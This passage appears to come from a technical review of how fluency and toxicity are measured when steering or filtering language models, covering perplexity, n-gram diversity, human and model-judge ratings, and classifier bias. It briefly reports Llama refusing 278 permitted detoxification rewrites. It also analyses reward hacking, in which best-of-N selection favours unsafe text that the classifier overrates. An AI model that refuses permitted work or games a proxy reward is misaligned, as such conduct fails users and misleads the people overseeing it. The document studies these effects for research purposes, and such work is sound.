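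For example, suppose the evaluator assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two good endings for a sentence. A system that uses both endings in these proportions has an average surprise of 0.67 nats at that point, while one that always uses the more probable ending has 0.51. The second system has lower perplexity because it never uses the other ending, even though its sentences are no more fluent.

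Perplexity differs most from human judgments of fluency when text repeats. Suppose a system writes a ten-token sentence with a surprise of 3 nats per token, then repeats it four times. A language model easily predicts the rest of a loop once it has started, so assume 0.2 nats per token for the copies. The average over all 50 tokens is 0.76 nats, which gives a perplexity of 2.1. Fifty tokens of ordinary prose at 3 nats each would have a perplexity of 20, even though any reader would prefer the prose.

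Perplexity also penalises good but unusual wording. If the evaluator gives "sheets" a probability of 30% after "the rain came down in", and "ropes" only 0.05%, choosing "ropes" adds 6.4 nats. In a 20-token text, this raises perplexity by 38%. A misplaced word with the same probability would raise perplexity by the same amount, so perplexity can't distinguish a fresh image from a mistake.

The result also depends on the evaluator. In Saglam and Kalogerias' test, described in the previous section, changing the evaluator moved Gemma from the most fluent of four models to the least fluent. A similar problem arises when researchers use GPT-2 XL to compare diffusion models with GPT-2. GPT-2 XL was trained on the same web text as the smaller GPT-2 models, so it is likely to predict their text better than an unrelated model's.

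Studies of diffusion models depend more on an outside evaluator than other studies do, because a left-to-right model can compute the exact probability of any text, while a diffusion model is trained on a lower bound of that probability and usually can't compute the exact value. Diffusion models sometimes produce mismatched words when they fill several positions at once. The evaluator detects these mismatches, so some of the high perplexity of their text comes from real errors.

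### Distinct n-grams and acceptability

Because perplexity can't detect lost variety, many studies also count distinct n-grams. An n-gram is a run of $n$ neighbouring words or tokens, and the distinct-$n$ score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total. "The cat sat on the mat and the cat slept" has ten words, seven of them different, so its distinct-1 score is 70%. Eight of its nine word pairs are different (89%), and so are all eight of its triples (100%).

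This measure easily detects loops. If the ten tokens of the repeated sentence above are all different, the whole text has a distinct-1 score of only 20%, and the scores for pairs and triples are almost the same. But a high score doesn't mean the text is good, since words drawn at random from a dictionary would score close to 100%. Scores also fall as texts get longer, because common words recur, so the texts being compared should be the same length.

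To check grammar, researchers often use a classifier trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a collection of sentences from the linguistics literature that experts marked as acceptable or not. They report the percentage of generated texts that the classifier accepts. It can penalise jumbled word order that a count of distinct n-grams would miss. However, it is trained on single, mostly short sentences, not on passages that run over several sentences and stop in the middle of one. It also does little to detect whether a grammatical text is dull or untrue.

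Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, provide a useful test of this classifier because they also applied it to human writing. They fine-tuned language models to remove the toxicity from comments while keeping the meaning, and compared them with other systems and with human rewrites on 671 test sentences.

| Source of the rewrites | Judged acceptable | Similarity to the original |
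|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by Yu and colleagues | 88.4% | 82.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted with five examples | 96.7% | 58.6 |
| DetoxLLM, trained on rewrites by ChatGPT | 97.6% | 59.2 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that modern systems all score so well on fluency that the metric hardly separates the best ones. But the eleven systems in this comparison range from 87.0% to 97.6%. The larger problem is that nine of them outscored the people. It seems unlikely that nearly all of these systems write better than humans, so the classifier probably gives tidy standard English higher scores than the casual style of online comments, which people keep when they rewrite a comment faithfully. The two highest-scoring systems also changed the meaning most.

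Refusals distort the comparison further. Without any examples or training, Llama refused to rewrite 278 of the 671 sentences, and Yu and colleagues left those out when they computed fluency. Llama scored 99.0% on the rest, the highest figure in the study. They list their trained model's lower fluency, 88.4%, as a limitation, and suggest that the model traded some naturalness for faithfulness. But its score is almost exactly the human one, so the model may have learned to write more like the people whose rewrites it was trained on.

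### When fluency is the reward

Singhal and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how these metrics can come apart. They used Feynman–Kac steering again, but rewarded fluency instead of toxicity. They tried three rewards:

- low perplexity under GPT-2
- low perplexity under a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it
- a high score from a CoLA classifier

The program ran four particles, and GPT-2 XL computed the final perplexities. The prompts, text length and number of resamplings were the same as in the toxicity experiment. The table gives averages over three runs and includes GPT-2 Medium, a left-to-right model with as many parameters as SSD-LM, for comparison.

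| System | Perplexity | Judged acceptable | Distinct words | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 14.1 | 87.6% | 54% | 89% |
| SSD-LM, unmodified | 23.2 | 68.3% | 46% | 83% |
| SSD-LM, ten times the steps | 18.8 | 76.6% | 46% | 81% |
| SSD-LM, GPT-2 reward | 11.0 | 80.0% | 40% | 73% |
| SSD-LM, trigram reward | 14.1 | 77.4% | 41% | 76% |
| SSD-LM, CoLA reward | 17.4 | 95.7% | 45% | 80% |
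| MDLM, unmodified | 85.3 | 28.9% | 57% | 91% |
| MDLM, GPT-2 reward | 49.0 | 39.8% | 52% | 86% |
| MDLM, trigram reward | 40.3 | 37.0% | 50% | 87% |
| MDLM, CoLA reward | 73.6 | 69.8% | 59% | 88% |

The trigram reward cut MDLM's perplexity by more than half, but the share of acceptable texts rose only from 28.9% to 37.0%. The CoLA reward had the opposite effect. It lowered perplexity by just 14% while raising acceptability to 69.8%. Perplexity therefore ranks the trigram version far ahead, and acceptability ranks the CoLA version far ahead. (The paper's prose gives slightly different trigram results, with perplexity falling from 79.2 to 37.2 and acceptability rising from 30.0% to 35.3%, but the pattern is the same.)

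The drop in perplexity is unsurprising, because resampling with a predictability reward copies the more predictable texts, and a related evaluator will give those texts lower perplexity too. This is especially true of the GPT-2 reward, because the evaluator is a larger version of the same model. The CoLA scores have a similar problem, since a CoLA classifier both chose and scored the texts, with no separate check like the holdout classifier in the toxicity test. Each reward improved its own metric most clearly, except that on MDLM, the trigram reward oddly lowered GPT-2 XL's perplexity more than the GPT-2 reward did. This may be because early guesses at the text contain many mismatched words, which affect a trigram model's predictions for only the next two words but can disrupt GPT-2's for the rest of the text.

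The clearest comparison is between GPT-2 Medium and SSD-LM with the trigram reward, which both have a perplexity of 14.1 and so are equally fluent by that measure. Yet the classifier rated 87.6% of GPT-2 Medium's texts acceptable and only 77.4% of SSD-LM's, and SSD-LM used fewer distinct words (41% compared with 54%). With the GPT-2 reward, SSD-LM's perplexity dropped to 11.0, well below GPT-2 Medium's, but its texts were still less often acceptable and even less varied. No steered version of either diffusion model matched GPT-2 Medium on both perplexity and acceptability.

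SSD-LM also improved without any reward when it took ten times as many steps. Perplexity fell from 23.2 to 18.8 and acceptability rose by eight points, while the share of distinct words stayed at 46%. That share dropped to 40% under the GPT-2 reward, so at least some of the reward's reduction in perplexity probably came from lost variety, the first term in the formula above.

Counting distinct n-grams would be just as misleading on its own. Unmodified MDLM had more distinct words than GPT-2 Medium, although the classifier rejected most of its texts.

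Resampling had a much smaller advantage here than in the toxicity experiments. Singhal and colleagues write that steering SSD-LM with four particles outperforms best-of-N with twice as many samples, but their table shows this only for the GPT-2 reward, and barely (11.0 against 11.2). Best-of-8 was slightly better with the other two rewards. Four resampled particles were about as good as eight finished texts, which still roughly halves the work for the diffusion model. SSD-LM often produces fairly fluent texts without steering, so best-of-N doesn't need many samples to include one.

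The experiment can't settle which version people would prefer to read, because Singhal's team evaluated the texts only with automatic metrics.

### What readers thought of filtered text

Welbl and colleagues used human raters in their study of the test-time filter that draws up to four continuations and returns an inoffensive one. A pool of 49 annotators rated 300 texts for each setting, and each text received at least three ratings. Annotators saw a prompt from RealToxicityPrompts in black and the model's continuation in blue, and judged only the continuation. The texts had up to 100 tokens and always ended with a complete sentence.

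Besides judging toxicity, the annotators answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to three questions about quality. A continuation was grammatical if its sentences were well formed. It was comprehensible if a reader could understand it and it contained no contradictions or impossible attributes, such as "yellow sounds". It was consistent if its topic and style matched the prompt.

With the test-time filter alone, the average scores were 0.98 for comprehensibility, 0.93 for consistency and 0.97 for grammar, compared with 0.98, 0.92 and 0.98 for the unmodified model. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, since with 300 texts, scores this high are uncertain by roughly 0.01, and the consistency score by somewhat more. Readers found no sign that the filter had harmed the writing, which fits the earlier argument that rejection sampling keeps the model's own texts in their original proportions.

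The other methods did about as well:

| System | Comprehensible | Consistent | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data below 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Training data below 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Training data below 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Training data below 0.05, plus test-time filter | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| PPLM | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The largest difference from the unmodified model is PPLM's gain of 0.04 in consistency. The paper's main text reports this as a difference in grammar, but the full results show that it is in consistency. PPLM sometimes produces degenerate text, so Welbl and colleagues discarded its most repetitive samples before the annotators saw them, using a cut-off of 0.5 on the average of the distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3 scores. The ratings therefore apply to PPLM with a repetition filter, and we can't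 tell from them how often readers would dislike the text PPLM produces on its own.

Filtering the training data raised perplexity but barely changed readers' ratings. The strictest filter raised the model's loss on a standard set of Wikipedia articles from 2.87 to 3.14, a 31% increase in perplexity. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from its wider context, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, while an unfiltered model less than a third of the size scored 41.9%. Yet readers gave the model's texts the same grammar score with the filter as without it, and the other two scores fell by only 0.01 and 0.02.

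The loss in perplexity could still be real, because perplexity here measures how well the model predicts human text, while the annotators read text that the model wrote. A model that has lost some ability to follow a long passage can still write a short, grammatical one. It was also easy for a text to score well on the annotators' questions. The unmodified model scored 0.98 for grammar, so the scale had almost no room to distinguish good writing from merely correct writing. Nobody asked the annotators whether a text was interesting, natural or informative, or whether they would have preferred another continuation of the same prompt.

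The ratings themselves are somewhat uncertain. Welbl and colleagues deliberately included extra texts with high toxicity scores, and found that their instructions left it unclear how to rate the toxicity of half-comprehensible text. They report annotator agreement for toxicity, which doesn't directly show how reliably people answered the questions about quality.

If a filter removed a whole subject, neither human ratings nor perplexity would necessarily reveal it. Perplexity might miss the change because filtering can raise the loss only by a limited amount. When Welbl and colleagues measured a best-of-N filter on Wikipedia sentences about different groups of people, the loss rose by 0.09 to 0.13 nats per token, which is a 9% to 14% rise in perplexity. Annotators who read one acceptable text at a time cannot tell which texts are missing. Detecting the gap requires comparing many outputs by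 topic.

### A language model as judge

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so some recent studies use another language model to rate fluency. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rate text from CausalDetox, which steers attention heads rather than resampling. The model gave a text 0 if it was gibberish, 1 if it was partly understandable but awkward, and 2 if it was fluent, coherent and well formed. The paper reports both these scores and perplexity for dozens of settings, which allows a detailed comparison.

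Perplexity and the judge's scores agree when the damage is severe. In the main tests of steering strength, on three datasets, eight settings raised perplexity above 25. The judge gave none of them an average score above 0.77, compared with 1.40 to 1.97 for the unmodified models. So a large jump in perplexity from this kind of steering is a good warning that the text has broken down.

Human readers and perplexity no longer agree about fluency when the changes are smaller. All the results in the next table come from LLaMA-3-8B on the ToxiGen dataset, and every change was meant to reduce toxicity.

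| Change to the model | Perplexity | Rated fluency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.01 | 1.50 |
| Steering 36 heads chosen by the causal method, α = 5 | 13.02 | 1.74 |
| Steering heads that best predict toxicity | 19.42 | 1.49 |
| Steering 36 heads strongly, with a vector fitted to each input, α = 10 | 18.46 | 0.71 |
| Switching off 36 heads that best predict toxicity | 30.53 | 1.53 |

Two of these settings have perplexities of about 19, yet the judge found one as fluent as the original model and the other mostly incoherent or awkward. Switching off 36 heads more than doubled perplexity but did not lower rated fluency. Some of the smaller rating differences are probably noise, since the paper reports margins of around ±0.3 for LLaMA's main scores on this dataset. A gap of 0.78 between two settings with nearly the same perplexity is harder to explain as noise.

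Similar percentage rises in perplexity can also accompany very different drops in rated fluency, depending on the model. On ParaDetox, steering 36 heads with $\alpha=10$ raised LLaMA's perplexity by 68% and Vicuna's by 62%, but LLaMA's rated fluency fell from 1.47 to 0.79, while Vicuna's fell only from 1.78 to 1.58. On ToxiGen, steering Vicuna's most predictive heads barely changed perplexity (12.15 to 12.31) but lowered the fluency rating from 1.59 to 1.28.

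GPT-4o-mini's ratings aren't necessarily right when they disagree with perplexity. It is a language model too, and may share the evaluator's bias toward conventional text. Its three-point scale also can't separate adequate writing from excellent writing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic metrics are imperfect substitutes for human judgement, and added a small human evaluation.

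The human evaluation used 20 prompts from each of the three datasets and three versions of LLaMA's output. Two annotators rated fluency from 0 to 2 without knowing which version they were reading. Both had co-written the paper, so they weren't independent of the project. The table shows their ratings beside the automatic scores, averaged here over the three datasets.

| Version of LLaMA-3-8B | Perplexity | GPT-4o-mini | Human raters |
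|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 14.1 | 1.46 | 1.89 |
| Steering the most predictive heads | 17.3 | 1.34 | 1.75 |
| CausalDetox | 14.5 | 1.46 | 1.79 |

The older steering method ranks last on all three measures, but they differ on how much CausalDetox reduces fluency. With CausalDetox, perplexity rose by less than 3% and GPT-4o-mini's score did not change, but the human raters' score fell by 0.10, compared with 0.14 for the older method. The human scores were also higher throughout, so GPT-4o-mini seems to grade more strictly than people, at least on this scale.

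The sample is too small to support firm conclusions about these differences. With 60 texts per version and two ratings each, CausalDetox's advantage over the older method amounts to about five rating points in total. It may be even less, because according to the instructions annotators would rate 60 outputs altogether, while three versions of 60 prompts make 180. The 91% agreement between the two raters is also less impressive than it looks, because most texts got the top score. If every rating was a 1 or a 2, two people assigning ratings at random in the same proportions would agree 69% of the time.

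One of the paper's examples shows a fault that an overall fluency score can easily miss. The unmodified model had continued a prompt about how women should be submissive to their husbands. In the CausalDetox version, the sentence contradicts its opening and reads "do as they say is an outdated notion". The new meaning is clear and inoffensive, but the two halves don't fit together grammatically. A steering method that has to reverse a toxic prompt may often produce a grammatical break like this, while most of the surrounding words remain predictable.

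### What a larger reader study would need

The human evidence on resampling comes only from Welbl and colleagues' filter, which chooses among at most four finished texts. Neither human study covered text from sequential Monte Carlo or a diffusion model, where selection acts many times on unfinished text and can move it much further from what the model would normally write. Good ratings for the filter can't be assumed to apply to those methods, particularly when strong steering concentrates the particles on a few similar openings.

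A study of this question would need more texts than Wang and colleagues used. If about four in five texts get the top score and the rest get one point less, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 2 requires roughly 240 texts per method. Welbl's 300 would be enough. Side-by-side comparisons of two continuations of the same prompt would probably be more sensitive, since a reader can prefer one text even when both are grammatical.

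Readers would also have to see several outputs from the same system together, because lost variety is one of the main side effects of resampling and annotators can't detect it when they rate each text alone. A system that gave every user the same polite, well-formed sentence would get excellent ratings for grammar and comprehensibility, along with a very low perplexity.

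## What goes wrong when a toxicity classifier does the choosing?

Every method described so far treats the classifier's score as if it were toxicity itself. The score is wrong for some texts, and selecting by score favours toxic texts that the classifier rates as harmless. Searching over more candidates strengthens this effect, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

### Why a larger search can pick worse texts

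A text can get an excellent score because it is harmless or because the classifier overrated it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N to an auction, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. Similarly, the text that best-of-N selects is often one that the classifier overrated.

Suppose a classifier ranks all of a model's continuations from least to most harmless. People would accept 60% of the texts in the bottom half, 95% of those in the next 49%, and only half of those in the top 1%, because the classifier scores politely worded contempt as harmless.

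| Draws | Winner comes from the top 1% | Winner is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 77% |
| 4 | 4% | 91% |
| 6 | 6% | 92% |
| 64 | 47% | 74% |
| 256 | 92% | 53% |

With 64 draws the program does worse than with no selection at all, although the average classifier score keeps rising.

In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or study the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier. They report that it systematically misses implicit hate speech, which readers recognise only with background knowledge. A program that uses its scores to avoid toxicity would tend to keep such text.

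Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as $N$ grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, for example by rising and then falling, as in the table. Their theorem covers any bounded true reward, which seems too broad. Suppose people accept only the texts between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the classifier's ranking and those above the 99.99th. Best-of-N then returns an acceptable text 40% of the time with one draw, 59% with four, 1% with a hundred, and almost always with 100,000, so the average true reward rises, falls and rises again. The result holds for best-of-N when true quality rises and then falls along the ranking, which is probably the more common case.

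Best-of-N can choose poorly even when the reward model's average error is small. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang and colleagues, whose analysis Sriraman and Block answered, construct hard cases where best-of-N falls short of a better policy by at least about $0.17\,\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$ in true reward, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on texts the language model generates. Going from 4 draws to 100 makes this minimum loss five times as large, even though the reward model is no less accurate.

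*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that the rise and fall also appears in practice, for best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Mathematics is a convenient test because a program can check the answers. Finding the turning point for toxicity would take human ratings at every $N$.

### When one model filters and another ranks

A program may use a safety classifier only to filter texts, then choose among those that pass by another reward, such as helpfulness. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study the case where the chosen text has passed the filter but is unsafe.

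Without the ranking step, extra draws don't cause this kind of harm. Suppose the filter passes 5% of toxic texts and blocks 5% of harmless ones, and the program returns the first text that passes. If 10% of a prompt's continuations are toxic, 0.6% of the returned texts are toxic. If 90% are toxic, 32% of the returned texts are. These shares stay the same however many draws the program is allowed.

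Ranking the texts that pass a safety filter by reward can raise the chance of returning an unsafe one. Wachi and colleagues prove that if the unsafe texts that pass the filter are more likely than the safe ones to get extremely high rewards, this chance approaches 100% as the number of samples $N$ grows. This can happen even when the filter is nearly perfect. If one text in a thousand is unsafe, passes the filter and outranks every safe text, then choosing the top-ranked of 3,000 samples will return an unsafe text 95% of the time.

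Their experiment with language models used harmful requests, not RealToxicityPrompts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 replies to each of 714 test prompts. The safety classifier Llama Guard filtered the replies, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. Nobody had labelled all the replies by hand, so they treated the labels from another classifier, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, as correct.

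With one draw, 9.1% of the returned replies were unsafe by that standard. With 256 draws ranked by Beaver, the figure rose to 13.4%. When a different reward model, Skywork, ranked the same replies, it was 6.8%. In 1.6% of cases, no safe reply had passed the filter, so the returned reply was unsafe whichever model did the ranking. The other unsafe results came from cases where an unsafe reply outscored every safe one, which happened 11.7% of the time with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

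The choice of reward model can determine whether a larger search helps or hurts. The increase with Beaver is far below the near-certain failure that the theory allows, and some of the 9.1% may reflect disagreement between two imperfect classifiers rather than unsafe text.

### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy is to stop at a moderate $N$. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm looks for the turning point. It needs a sample of texts with both classifier scores and true rewards, which for toxicity are human ratings of the model's own output.

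Another option is to select more softly, for example by importance resampling with a lower $\lambda$, which Khalaf and colleagues call "soft best-of-n". They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many texts. Because $\mu$ need not be a whole number, the user can select more gently than best-of-2. When rewards are evenly spread, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the model is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the usual target, the reward-tilted distribution, at the same average reward. It is therefore a good approximation of that target, but it will still over-optimise if $\mu$ is too large.

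Wachi and colleagues limit how far selection can concentrate on a few texts. Let $\kappa$ be the share of unsafe texts among those that pass the filter. Let $C$ be the factor by which selection has raised a text's probability, averaged over the texts it returns. The share of unsafe texts in the output is then at most

$$\kappa+\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

If 1% of the passing texts are unsafe and $C=2$, no reward model can raise the unsafe share above about 11%, however many draws are taken. The method caps $C$ by clipping extreme rewards and penalising concentration. This guarantee covers only the worst case, so the method can still do worse than ordinary best-of-N. With Skywork and 256 draws, it returned unsafe replies 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N.

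*From Curiosity to Caution* adapts "pessimism", the reinforcement learning principle of discounting uncertain rewards. With this method, accuracy on GSM8K kept improving as $N$ grew.

A program can also require two classifiers to agree that a text is harmless. If each passes 5% of toxic texts and their errors are independent, only 0.25% get past both. But most toxicity classifiers learn from similar online comments, so they may miss the same texts. If the second classifier passes half of the toxic texts that the first passed, 2.5% get through. The two together may also block nearly 10% of harmless texts if each blocks 5%.

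### After detoxification, people often reject the high scores

Classifiers also flag some harmless texts as toxic, and these make up a larger share of the flagged texts as a model becomes less toxic. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 8% of a model's texts are toxic, 13% of the flagged texts are harmless. That share rises to 71% if only 0.5% of the model's texts are toxic.

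Welbl and colleagues found this pattern when annotators rated their models' continuations. Average human ratings and average Perspective scores fell together, so detoxification did reduce toxicity. But among continuations that scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew with stronger detoxification. With the strongest detoxification, most of these high-scoring continuations were false positives. In the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

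The human ratings are also uncertain. Across all the models, agreement between raters was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Welbl and colleagues consider this comparable to earlier work on toxicity, a subject on which people often disagree. They also found that classifier scores and human ratings tended to agree better on longer continuations than on the usual 20 tokens.

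They conclude that it's unclear whether lowering the scores further would make text less toxic to readers, so small differences between the best methods are hard to interpret. A drop in toxicity probability from 0.02 to 0.01, for example, could mean that a method removes more insults or that it avoids more harmless mentions of gay people.

### Harmless text that disappears

Suppose a model writes only harmless texts, 10% of them in one dialect, and the classifier wrongly flags 20% of the dialect texts and 5% of the rest. Out of every 100 texts, rejection sampling keeps on average 8 in the dialect and 85.5 others, so the dialect's share falls to $8/93.5$, or 8.6%.

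Best-of-N can remove much more of the dialect than a filter can, because it keeps only the best-scoring text instead of everything that passes. Suppose the dialect's share falls steadily along the classifier's ranking, from 20% among the texts with the worst scores to zero among those with the best. The dialect still makes up 10% of all texts, but best-of-N reduces its share to $20\%/(N+1)$. With four draws the share drops to 4%, and with sixteen to 1.2%, although none of the discarded texts was toxic.

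*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces such errors to the training data. Annotators who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic. Many truly toxic comments target minorities, so a classifier learns to associate words such as "gay" or "Muslim" with toxicity.

In their main measurements, they steered GPT-2 Medium away from toxic text and tested how well it predicted tweets that people had written. PPLM, the gradient-based method, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities. Perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English for the unmodified model, and almost 400 times as high with GeDi at its strongest setting.

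These figures exaggerate the damage a moderate setting would do. GeDi's default strength gave almost infinite perplexities, so Xu and colleagues used a hundredth of that strength in their main comparison. They also point out that the detoxification methods were trained on online comments, not tweets, which probably accounts for part of the damage.

Xu and colleagues also tried filtering finished texts with a best-of-10 filter, but left it out of the perplexity test because it doesn't change the model. They included it in a human evaluation, where crowdworkers compared each method's continuations with those of unmodified GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect and three raters per comparison. Raters found every method, including the filter, less fluent than the unmodified model, except for further training on non-toxic text. All the methods did worse after prompts in African-American English,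 mostly because the continuations changed the subject.

This result is less favourable to filtering than Welbl's, whose annotators saw no loss of quality. Xu's team used a smaller model, a different classifier and more draws, and their raters chose between two texts instead of grading one. The test is small, but it suggests that a filter can harm the writing more when the prompt is in a dialect that the classifier tends to score as toxic.

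Welbl and colleagues measured the loss of coverage mainly in models they had retrained on filtered data. Loss rose for every group, and most for text by or about marginalised groups:

- **Gender:** The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After the training data had been filtered, loss rose more for the sentences about women.
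- **Ethnicity:** Text about Hispanic Americans started with the lowest loss, 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, and had the largest increase.
- **Dialect:** Tweets in African-American English started at 5.53 and those in White-aligned English at 4.77, so perplexity was already about twice as high. Filtering the training data widened the gap.

Their output filter raised loss only slightly for every group but, as explained earlier, that doesn't clear it of bias.

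The same biases affect the measurement of toxicity. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, Perspective gave the original model a toxicity probability (the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is scored toxic) of 0.72 for African-American English and 0.59 for White-aligned English. Human raters found almost no difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10. Welbl and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on automatic scores. But if all the prompts within a group were equally likely to produce toxic text, those probabilities would correspond to about 5.0% and 3.5% of single continuations being scored toxic. The human study had only 100 rated texts per group and standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so it couldn't have detected a difference that small.

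Some people wouldn't count all of these flagged texts as errors. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity, so it can't safely use slurs that a minority has reclaimed, even if members of that minority can. But their argument doesn't justify removing a whole dialect or every mention of a group.

Better classifiers might reduce the problem. In 2021, Xu and colleagues suggested changing how annotators label the data, or training classifiers to resist misleading correlations, but judged the second approach far from perfect. Hartmann and colleagues still list African-American English, reclaimed slurs and LGBTQIA+ content among what Perspective flags too often. They want a successor to take account of who is speaking, who is the target and what came before. A program that scores continuations could at least give the classifier the prompt as context.

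### Can the Perspective API still serve as a yardstick?

A test is circular if the classifier that chose the texts also grades them. If it wrongly accepted a text during selection, it will wrongly accept it again in the evaluation. A holdout classifier, which played no part in the selection, can reveal the problem. When Yadala Chanchu and colleagues steered a model towards toxicity in one test, the steering classifier rated 71% of texts toxic and the holdout classifier 51%. But a holdout classifier can't reveal errors that both classifiers make. Hartmann and colleagues describe a wider form of this circularity, in which developers use Perspective to filter a model's training data and then to grade the model.

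Jigsaw has also retrained the API's model over time, without version numbers or change logs. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pozzobon and colleagues, who rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by a net 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks.

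Even scores from a single version are easy to misread. According to Jigsaw documentation that Hartmann and colleagues cite, the scores are normalised to data that is half toxic and half not. If only 2% of texts are toxic, and the toxic and harmless ones otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's data, a text that scores 0.7 has about a 4.5% chance of being toxic, not 70%. This alone could produce many false positives among a detoxified model's outputs.

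Hartmann and colleagues also report that the API scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation didn't mention. That is more than enough for 20 tokens, but a 1,000-token text has perhaps 4,500 characters, so its score would cover only about the first ninth unless the researchers submitted it in pieces.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the Perspective API's last day and offers no direct help with migration. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February 2026. Methods that use the API as their reward, such as TIDE, will need another scorer.

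Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. These will help researchers compare a new classifier with Perspective, but no archive can include scores for the new continuations that every experiment generates. To compare a future method with an old one, researchers will need the old method's texts so that they can score both with the same classifier.

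There is no standard replacement yet. Hartmann and colleagues find weaknesses in all the main candidates:

- **Detoxify** is open and researchers can keep a fixed copy, but it learned from Jigsaw's data and shares its idea of toxicity. Its own documentation warns that it tends to score profanity as toxic whatever the tone, and that it may be biased against vulnerable minorities.
- **OpenAI's moderation service** is free, but it has a fixed set of thirteen categories, and the company can change the model behind it without changing its name.
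- **Llama Guard and ShieldGemma** have downloadable weights and let the user write the definition of harmful text. Results then depend on that wording, so researchers have to publish it.

Some website operators are turning to general-purpose language models to detect toxicity. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse, one participant recommends a feature based on such a model because each community can adapt it. Using such a model to score samples could be expensive, since resampling may need many classifier calls per text.

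### Languages other than English

Perspective covers 18 languages, but its scores aren't comparable across them. Hartmann and colleagues cite one study that found German text rated more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Another found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A program that used these scores to choose among continuations in both languages could pick the Hindi insult over a harmless English sentence that scored 0.2.

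There is little evidence on resampling in other languages. In the closest study, *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) retrained multilingual models on non-toxic sentences in one language and measured toxicity in several. The 8-billion-parameter Aya Expanse model started with an average Perspective score of 23%. Training on Spanish lowered the score by 10.4 percentage points and training on German by 9.3, while training on Hindi raised it by 9.6 points and training on Chinese by 8.2.

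Beniwal and colleagues attribute the differences to shared scripts and to how much of each language the model saw in training. The scores could also reflect how well Perspective handles each language. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on Perspective alone because they had no other robust tool for measuring toxicity across languages.
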